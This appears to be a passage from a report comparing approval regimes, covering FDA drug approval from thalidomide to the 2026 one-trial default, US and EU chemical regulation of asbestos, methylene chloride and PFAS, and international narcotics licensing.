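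Thalidomide exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. When the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey judged the safety data inadequate and asked for more. Each new submission restarted the review period. Kelsey worried about reports of nerve damage in British patients and did not yet know of any birth defects. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in babies. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

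Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but some Americans still received it. Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called investigation, and many of those doctors kept no proper records.

In October 1962, Congress amended the law to bar companies from selling a new drug until the FDA explicitly approved it. The amendments also gave the FDA authority over human trials and required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had proposed the requirement to show effectiveness before the scandal, in a campaign directed mainly at high drug prices. The requirement also bears on safety, because a drug that does nothing for the patient cannot justify even a small risk.

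The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The controls are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation, according to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

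### From animals to the market

A company first tests a drug on animals, usually one rodent species and one non-rodent species, to learn which doses cause harm and which organs they damage. These tests can miss harm to humans. Thalidomide damages the foetuses of rabbits and monkeys but largely spares those of rats and mice, so a company could have tested it on pregnant rodents and found little wrong.

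Before testing the drug in people, the company files an investigational new drug application. The trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days, an ethics board has approved it and the volunteers consent. At this stage the company can still proceed without the FDA's explicit approval, as it could with sales under the 1938 act, but the trial exposes only a few dozen people.

Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 volunteers, who start on a very low dose. In 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill, with several organs failing, but they survived. Because the trial was small, only six people were harmed, though the investigators could have reduced the harm further by waiting to see how the first man reacted before injecting the others.

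In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and investigators look for a useful dose and early signs of benefit. Phase III typically involves several hundred to 3,000 patients. Investigators randomly assign them to the new drug or a comparison such as a placebo, and preferably neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. About one in ten drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market.

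The company then submits its application. FDA staff reanalyse the patient data, inspect factories and sometimes consult outside experts. They normally aim to decide within ten months, or six for a priority drug. Companies must keep reporting adverse events after approval.

### What 3,000 clean patients prove

Each phase exposes more people than the one before, on the strength of what the earlier patients experienced. How much their experience proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure with probability *p*. The chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

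(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may well be zero, but a trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug without a single case therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later use the drug, that rate would mean 10,000 cases.

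| Stage | Patients without a case | Highest plausible rate | People at the next stage | Cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 80 | 1 in 27 | 300 | 11 |
| Phase II | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Phase III | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

In this example, exposure grows about fourfold and then tenfold between trial phases. After approval it grows more than 3,000-fold, but this takes months or years because doctors adopt a new drug gradually. That gives the FDA some time to act on early reports.

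The bound holds only if the trial patients resemble later users and someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 80, the harm could still affect 1 in 50 people in that age group. A thalidomide trial that included no women in early pregnancy would have set no limit on the risk of birth defects, however many other patients took part.

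Trials can also be too short to detect harms that develop slowly. International guidelines suggest that companies study a drug for long-term use in about 1,500 people, with as few as 100 taking it for a year. A harm that takes a year to appear could therefore affect 3% of users and go undetected in the trials. The Hospitalist reports, citing work by Joseph Ross of Yale University and colleagues, that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

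The painkiller bromfenac went on sale in the United States in 1997. No trial patient had suffered serious liver injury, but liver test results had been worse in people who took it for a long time, so the label limited treatment to ten days. Within a year, four users had died and eight had needed liver transplants. The trials had given a useful warning, but eleven of these twelve patients had taken the drug for longer than the label allowed.

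The rule of three does not help with harms that are already common. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. In 2004 a long trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on the drug, against 0.78 on a placebo, and Merck withdrew it. At those rates, a six-month trial with 1,500 patients in each group would produce about 11 events in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group. A conventional statistical test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Doctors in ordinary practice would also struggle to notice the increase, because heart attacks are already common in older patients.

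### Useless drugs and missing ones

Larger and longer trials would catch more of these harms, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work, and companies would abandon some of those drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted a model to data from before the 1962 amendments, and it predicted about 40 new drugs a year without them. The actual number was about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law and found little sign that it had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated the net cost to patients as equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

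Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged these methods in 1975. Peltzman had judged drugs largely by their sales, assuming that doctors stop prescribing drugs that do not work. That assumption is doubtful, since many patients recover anyway and their doctors may credit the drug. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, reviewers eventually judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

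The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the amendments probably reduced innovation, but by much less than Peltzman thought. Counting new drugs also gives the loss of a cure the same weight as the loss of a near-copy of an existing pill.

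Officials have more reason to fear wrongly approving a drug than preventing a useful one, because the victims of a wrongly approved drug can be identified and can testify before Congress, while people who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed don't know it. This changed with AIDS in the 1980s, because patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that this lets a company rely on a surrogate measure that predicts benefit and confirm the benefit later. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be a shrinking tumour instead of longer life.

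Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) proposed a more systematic adjustment in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* The usual statistical test passes 2.5% of useless drugs. A looser test would pass more useless drugs but miss fewer effective ones. The researchers weighted each error by the burden of the disease and calculated the threshold that would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was below 1.5%, stricter than the current 2.5%.

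The proposal makes explicit a judgement that regulators otherwise make case by case, but its effects depend heavily on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 do. Trials with a 25% threshold would pass 225 of the 900 useless drugs, so even if they passed every effective one, more than two-thirds of the approved drugs would be useless. A dying patient might accept those odds, but approval would also weaken the company's reason to find out which drugs worked, and each patient could lose time, money and comfort to a drug that did not work.

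### Why a veto produces more testing

Peltzman treated testing as a cost that the law adds to a fixed stock of ideas. In later theories of approval regulation, the firm chooses how much to test with the regulator's decision in mind. Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting (2007) and Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019) built two of the main models. The firm pays for evidence, the regulator observes it, and both revise their estimate of the probability that the product is good. The regulator requires a higher probability to approve the product than the firm would require to sell it, so the firm tests for longer than it otherwise would.

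Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that half of all candidate drugs are good, and that a small trial succeeds 80% of the time with a good drug and 20% of the time with a bad one. Each success multiplies the odds that the drug is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. A firm that profits from every sale but bears only part of the harm might sell a drug untested, with even odds that it is good. A regulator that wants 95% confidence must wait until successes outnumber failures by three, because a lead of two gives only 94%. The firm keeps paying for trials until it reaches that lead or gives up.

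| Lead the regulator requires | Firm gives up when failures lead by | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 94% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 0.3% |

Raising the required lead from three to four removes most of the remaining bad drugs and loses almost no good ones, as long as the firm is equally persistent. But if the extra trials make the project so expensive that the firm gives up sooner, a quarter of the good drugs are lost. They are lost because the firm never applies for approval, not because the regulator refuses them. Carpenter and Ezell likewise observe that the main cost of such a regime comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

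In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm begins with better information than the regulator, but everyone can see the results of the experiments. Actual firms can conceal more, because a sponsor may see parts of its Phase III records that the regulator does not. A regulator that sees only the successes will approve bad drugs however strict its standard of evidence is.

A firm also has a longer-term reason to be honest with the FDA. Because patents expire, a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it will need the agency's approval again. A good reputation can make that approval more likely and faster, so even a profitable firm has much to lose by deceiving the agency. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most of the mathematical models leave out these repeated dealings, so the theory of them is less developed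 than the theory of testing.

The argument is weaker for a company with one drug and little cash, which may have no future applications to protect. Even large companies can be tempted to explain away signs of harm. Merck had one of the industry's biggest research programmes in 2000, when a trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, and kept selling Vioxx until 2004. It may have believed this, but the revenue from Vioxx gave it a reason to prefer that explanation, even if it also wanted to keep the FDA's goodwill.

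### What the FDA's success depends on

The veto works in a setting that suits it. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions, which they doubt that frontier AI yet meets.

| Condition | How medicine meets it |
|---|---|
| Regulators can define the product | The law attaches to a molecule, and thousands of patients' experiences with the same molecule can be added together |
| Regulators know who the developers are | Research is expensive, and a firm must come forward to claim a patent |
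| Tests can identify and measure the risks | Researchers know most kinds of harm and can estimate their frequency |
| Regulators can see that testing takes place | Firms register drugs before human trials, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part |
| Regulators can see development and sale | Insurers, prescribers and enforcement agencies make secret products hard to market |
| The industry and professions support oversight | There are few enough firms to watch, and doctors enforce standards of their own |

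Regulation partly created several of these conditions. When Richardson-Merrell distributed thalidomide tablets in 1960, American regulators could not tell who was testing which drugs on whom. The 1962 amendments and the rules that followed required companies to notify the FDA before starting human trials. A new regulator might likewise create some of the conditions it needs, but a statute cannot supply a way to measure risk that scientists have not invented.

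The regime reaches its limit where one of its conditions fails. Americans buy many dietary supplements for their supposed health effects, and the sellers need no approval. Narcotics police help to suppress the unlicensed manufacture of other substances, under laws that mix bans and permits differently. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this.

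### After approval

The FDA loses much of its leverage when it approves a drug. Until then, a company can't earn anything from the drug without finishing the studies needed for approval. After approval, the company can keep selling the drug while leaving later studies unfinished, and it has a reason to do so because the results could be unfavorable.

In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) followed the 20 new therapeutic drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had required 85 further studies of these drugs. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of these requirements (31%) and submitted another 8 for review. By then, five of the drugs had received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

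These studies mattered most for the eight drugs that had received expedited review. A median of 104 patients had taken the active drug in their efficacy trials, compared with 580 for the drugs under standard review. By the rule of three, if none of 104 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 35. With 580 patients, that limit falls to about 1 in 190. The FDA may also have had safety data from other patients, but it had postponed more of the proof for the expedited drugs until after approval, when companies deliver it least reliably.

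Newer figures are little better. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* examined legally required studies in children for drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies completed fewer than a quarter of these studies by the original due date, and fewer than 60% within ten years. Children are hard to recruit for trials, so lack of effort does not explain all of the delay. Still, findings that a drug was ineffective or unsafe in children took about eight years to be added to its label.

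Ross and colleagues found that 32% of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a serious safety warning or were withdrawn (summarised in HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*). Only three were withdrawn, and many of the drugs with a new warning remain worth taking. The system did find these problems, but the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of safety events.

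Once a drug is on sale, the burden of proof in practice passes to the regulator, and withdrawal can be slow even after a required study fails. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth. A larger trial showed in 2019 that it did not work. The manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not remove the drug until April 2023.

### How thalidomide came back

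The FDA has kept more control over thalidomide, a drug whose danger it understood well. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient as a sedative and saw the patient's painful skin inflammation clear up. The FDA approved the drug for this complication of leprosy in July 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006.

Approval came with conditions on every prescription. The company Celgene had to register each doctor, pharmacy and patient. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test before starting treatment, weekly for the first month and regularly after that. Male patients had to use condoms, because the drug passes into semen. Pharmacists could supply no more than 28 days' treatment at a time, with no automatic refills.

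These rules require new evidence for as long as a woman takes the drug. If a pregnancy test is missing, she cannot get the next prescription, so the burden of proof does not pass to the regulator as it does with most approved drugs. The controls are practical because the harm is specific, doctors know how it arises, and a cheap test can detect pregnancy before the drug is prescribed. In Brazil, where thalidomide was still used to treat leprosy under looser controls, it continued to cause birth defects long after the original disaster.

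### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA generally read the word "investigations" in the 1962 amendments to mean at least two successful trials. Congress loosened this in 1997 by confirming that the agency could accept one good trial together with "confirmatory evidence", according to AGG's *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation* (2020). In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced in a medical journal that this was the new default (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026).

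Their article acknowledges that requiring a second trial screens out more useless drugs. If companies tested 10,000 inert substances, about 250 would pass one trial by chance, and about 6 would pass two. But a second trial also rejects more of the drugs that work. If each trial detects 90% of them, only 81% pass both. The most important figure for patients is the share of approved drugs that are useless, which also depends on how many of the candidates work.

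| Candidates that work | Approved drugs that are useless, one trial | Approved drugs that are useless, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 58% | 3.6% |

Prasad and Makary argue in effect that modern drugs belong in the top row, because researchers now know much more about how a drug acts before they test it, and measurements such as blood markers can confirm the mechanism. They say a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and adds delay for little gain. They also point out that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if the mechanism is vague, the outcome is a surrogate or the first trial has flaws.

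Biological reasoning has failed badly before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients the drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Since irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death, the drugs seemed likely to save lives. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A plausible mechanism raises the odds that a drug works, but it is hard to know by how much, and companies now have a stronger reason to overstate the increase.

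The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 partly meets this objection. In it, the agency warns that when drugs seem unlikely to work before they are tested, the usual 2.5% threshold may let through too many useless ones. In the table's middle row, a single trial would need a threshold of about 0.28% to match the top row's 2.7%. The FDA also expects either strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or one highly persuasive trial. However, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the agency may sometimes accept a weaker statistical result. The law firm adds that the change could leave the FDA having to justify asking for a second trial. The statute has not changed, however, and the draft does not bind the agency.

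Approval based on a single study was already common before it became the default. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals most often relied on one study. According to AJMC, about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the past five years did so, and the new default will mainly affect drugs for common diseases, since single trials were already usual for cancer and rare diseases. Millions of people take drugs for common diseases. A second trial checks efficacy, but it also adds patients in whom a rare harm might appear. If dropping it halves the number of people who have taken the drug from 3,000 to 1,500, the highest plausible rate of an unseen harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The guidance still requires enough safety data for approval, so the FDA could insist on a larger single trial.

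The agency has also loosened other stages. In 2025 it announced plans to replace animal tests for some antibodies with computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue, and it offered selected companies reviews lasting one or two months. *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a further draft covering therapies tailored to individual patients, for whom a randomised trial may be impossible. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA began pairing companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner. A weaker test at approval can expose millions of people, far more than the few exposed by a faster start to Phase I.

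It is uncertain who will settle the final rules. Makary left in May 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee for his post, according to Inquisitr's *White House withdraws Heidi Overton FDA nomination amid GOP doubts* (2026). Prasad and Makary had paired the one-trial default with a plan to collect better data on drugs already in use. That plan depends on companies finishing the studies they have often left undone, and on the FDA having staff to press them to do so. The agency lost many employees in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

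## Who must prove harm or safety: industrial chemicals and narcotic drugs

A drug company must show that its product is safe enough before selling it. For decades the United States applied nearly the opposite rule to solvents, flame retardants and insulation, which companies could sell until the government proved them harmful. In 2007 the European Union (EU) moved much of the burden of proof to companies, often for the same substances. Industrial chemicals therefore come closest to allowing a direct comparison of the two approaches.

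Suppose 100 of 1,000 chemicals on sale are harmful, and studies give clear, correct answers for half of the harmful ones and half of the safe ones. If the regulator must prove harm, 50 harmful chemicals stay on sale. If companies must prove safety, no harmful chemicals stay on sale, but 450 safe ones leave the market. The burden of proof also affects how many studies companies do, because a company has little reason to pay for research on a doubtful product if the doubt keeps the product on sale.

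### Chemicals admitted without tests

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and the act let all of them stay on the market without testing. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it first. If the agency took no action, production could begin, much as a drug could go on sale under the 1938 act if the FDA did not object.

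The EPA could order a company to run tests only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to it on a large scale, so the agency often needed some evidence of harm before it could obtain more. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. It also reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Rothschild (2024) observes that companies have never safety-tested the vast majority of chemicals on the American market.

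### How the asbestos ban failed

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. Its fibres cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, had a panel review more than 100 studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1986 it proposed several options, including one to ban some products quickly and phase out the rest over ten years through permits. In 1989 it chose instead to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages.

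Asbestos companies challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic. They objected mainly that the act required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and a total ban was the most burdensome option. The EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest measure and moved to a harsher one only after showing that the milder one was inadequate.

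The court also objected to the costs. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. The judges remarked that, over the same period, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The rule as a whole would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But some of the bans cost far more per life than that average, and the court wanted the agency to justify each product separately.

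The EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years and treated any saved later as an unmeasured extra benefit. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so this probably understated the case for a ban. The omission still counted against the agency, because it bore the burden of proof and the judges would not let it rely on benefits it had not estimated.

The EPA had also banned some products that had no good substitute, arguing that companies could apply for a waiver if nobody invented one. The court answered that this would shift the burden to the companies, which would have to persuade the agency that they deserved a waiver. The court also faulted the EPA for declining to assess how dangerous the substitutes were, although some were known carcinogens. This was its strongest point, because a ban that moves workers from one carcinogen to another might save no lives.

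The demand that the EPA examine every milder measure is harder to defend. The act listed seven kinds of restriction, so a rule covering 20 products could require 140 assessments, before counting combinations of restrictions. A company could defeat the rule by finding one serious gap. The bans on new uses of asbestos and on a few products that had already left the market survived, but the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the original act.

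American consumption of asbestos nevertheless fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes by 2020. Lawsuits by sick workers, stricter workplace limits and better substitutes brought about most of the reduction the ban was meant to achieve. The remaining uses were mostly those where asbestos was hardest to replace.

### The 2016 reform in court

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It can order tests without first showing that there may be a risk. It must make a finding on each new chemical before production starts, so a company can no longer begin production just because the agency hasn't objected. The agency must evaluate chemicals already on sale on a timetable, but it still has to prove the risk.

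The EPA had completed restrictions on five existing chemicals under the new procedure by the end of 2024. The first, in March 2024, banned the remaining American uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Chlorine manufacturers used it in diaphragms, the porous barriers that keep chemicals apart during production. They had to stop importing it almost immediately but had at least five years to replace the diaphragms in their plants. A company converting several plants may take up to 12 years to finish the last one.

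Trade associations argued that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, adds that the EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but abandoned the effort that July. In May 2026 the chemical company Olin, one of the last users of chrysotile asbestos, dropped its lawsuit. Olin had asked the EPA for two more years to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*.

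On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 ban, left the new one in force. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), it dismissed all the challenges for lack of standing because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. The trade associations had not established which companies belonged to them when they sued, and the union had described thousands of workers exposed to asbestos gaskets without naming any of them. The court did not decide whether the EPA had justified the ban, so a challenger with better evidence of injury might still raise that issue later.

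In a similar dispute two months earlier, on 15 September, another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers whose fumes can kill within hours. The rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and set strict exposure limits for the other 13. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains that the court required proof of unreasonable risk for each use, whereas the EPA had made a single finding for the whole chemical. The court also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment. Congress had removed the words "least burdensome" from the act, but the act still allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary", which the judges read as a limit on broad bans.

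The EPA could try again and may be able to justify many of the restrictions one at a time, because its 2020 evaluation found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, 2026). Until it does, none of the rule's bans or limits applies. The agency is also rewriting its 2024 rule on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and told a court in March that it would finish in 2027 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026).

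The trade associations had wanted to use the same words against the asbestos ban. In a May filing, the American Chemistry Council (2026) and its allies dropped their challenge to the EPA's risk evaluation but still argued, among other things, that the ban went further than necessary. At the June hearing, the government's lawyer replied that if the agency could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see what it could ban, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers. Ten years after the reform, no court has reviewed the EPA's asbestos ban on its merits.

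### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in June 2007. Under an article headed "No data, no market", any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, from basic properties to long-term animal studies. Companies also had to register chemicals already on the market, by deadlines between 2010 and 2018. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

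Registration produced far more information than the American act had, but much of it was poor. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined more than 1,800 files on the highest-volume chemicals and reported in 2015 that over half failed at least one requirement. Companies often left out a study by citing tests of a similar chemical, without showing that the two were similar enough. ECHA initially had to check only 5% of files in detail, and the EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. Companies could usually keep selling a chemical while they corrected its file. Unlike drug approval, registration does not require ECHA to decide that a substance is safe before a company sells it.

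REACH has two ways to limit a registered chemical, and they place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Under restriction, a national government or ECHA prepares a case that a substance poses an unacceptable risk. ECHA's scientific committees assess the risks, the costs and the alternatives, and the European Commission then proposes a limit or ban for member states to vote on. If the authorities fail to make their case, companies can keep selling the substance.

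Authorisation begins with a list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. The list had about 250 entries by 2025. The Commission moves some of them to a shorter authorisation list, which had 59 entries by 2022, and gives each a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without permission. An applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits of use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Every permission has a review date.

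| Rule | Who must make the case | Result if the evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| US act, existing chemicals | EPA | The chemical stays on sale |
| US act, new chemicals since 2016 | EPA, which can demand data from the company | The company may sell only under restrictions, if at all |
| REACH registration | Company | The chemical stays off the market |
| REACH restriction | National authorities or ECHA | The chemical stays on sale |
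| REACH authorisation | Applicant | The use is illegal after the sunset date |

European courts have enforced the applicant's burden of proof. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, used in road markings and industrial paints, although Sweden had argued that safer pigments were available. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019, holding that the applicant had to resolve the Commission's doubts about alternatives before the Commission could grant permission. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, by contrast, the regulator lost partly because of uncertainty about substitutes.

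The weak point of authorisation is delay. A company that applies on time may keep using a substance after its sunset date until the Commission decides. For chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, the sunset date was September 2017. One application covered many users and several broad types of plating, and the Commission did not grant permission until December 2020. The EU's highest court annulled most of that permission in 2023, partly because the application had not adequately assessed the risk to workers. Requiring every user to prove its case had overloaded the authorities, and in 2025 ECHA proposed to replace authorisation for such chromium compounds with a restriction that would limit workers' exposure and factory emissions.

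The Commission has rarely refused an application. This could reflect weak scrutiny, but companies with a weak case may also have switched to another chemical without applying, as drug firms abandon products that they do not expect the FDA to approve. The number of refusals therefore does not measure the effect of authorisation. Comparing how much of each listed substance companies used before and after its sunset date would be more informative, though other causes, such as factories moving abroad, could also reduce use.

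### Ten thousand chemicals at once

Both American law and REACH restriction are slow when authorities must prove harm one substance at a time. This matters for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which manufacturers use in non-stick pans, waterproof jackets, firefighting foam and computer chips because their carbon-fluorine bonds resist heat, water and grease. The same bonds make PFAS break down extremely slowly in the environment. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026).

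When regulators restrict one PFAS, a manufacturer can often switch to a close relative about which scientists know less. If authorities needed five years for each of the 1,400 in use and could handle 20 at a time, they would take 350 years. Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed in January 2023 to restrict nearly the whole family. Their main argument is that these substances hardly break down, so concentrations will keep rising as long as companies release them, and a later ban will not remove what is already in the water. The authorities still bear the burden of proof, but they would have to meet it once for the group instead of once for each substance.

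The proposal would ban most uses after 18 months and give specific uses another 5 or 12 years where alternatives are not ready. Industry and other groups sent ECHA more than 5,600 comments, many asking for further exceptions. In 2025 the five countries added an option to let some industries keep using the chemicals if they control their emissions. Deciding on exceptions for hundreds of uses brings back some of the work that grouping the chemicals was supposed to avoid.

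ECHA finished its part of the PFAS restriction process on 19 November 2026, when its committee on costs and benefits adopted a final opinion. The formal process had by then taken almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a ban with specific exceptions (Jornal de Brasília, *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados "químicos eternos"*, 2026). The Commission is expected to propose the legislation in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Polluants éternels*, 2026), and member states must then vote on it.

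Narrower rules already apply. EU limits on PFAS in food packaging took effect in August 2026, as Houba (2026) reports in *EU packaging regulation enters into force*. The EU has also added one subgroup, the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, to its rules on persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026). However, the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states do not check whether companies obey the PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

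### A ban with a licensed channel

International drug law starts from a ban and makes an exception for medicine. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which has more than 180 parties, requires governments to limit the production, trade, use and possession of listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. A company could not sell heroin for pleasure even if it had evidence that the drug was safe. But morphine, which comes from the same poppy, may be supplied from licensed farms to hospital patients, and governments are supposed to measure that supply at every step.

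Each government estimates how much of each drug its patients and researchers will need in the coming year. It sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts in Vienna. The INCB can question the figures, and it sets an estimate for any country that fails to submit one. The estimate limits how much the country may make and import. A government can raise its estimate during the year if it explains why.

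Suppose a country estimates that it needs 120 kg of morphine for the year, and a wholesaler wants to import 30 kg. The health ministry issues an import certificate that lists the drug, the quantity, the buyer, the seller and the delivery deadline. The exporting government checks the certificate and the importing country's remaining allowance before it authorises the sale. A copy of that authorisation travels with the drug, and the importing government returns it with a note of the amount received. If only 28 kg arrives, both governments know that 2 kg is missing. The INCB can also compare the two governments' trade reports, as the OPCW does for chemicals and the IAEA does for nuclear material.

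Countries that grow poppies for opium must license the farmers and specify the plots. A state agency must buy the whole crop and take possession of it within four months of the harvest, which leaves farmers little time to sell some of it elsewhere.

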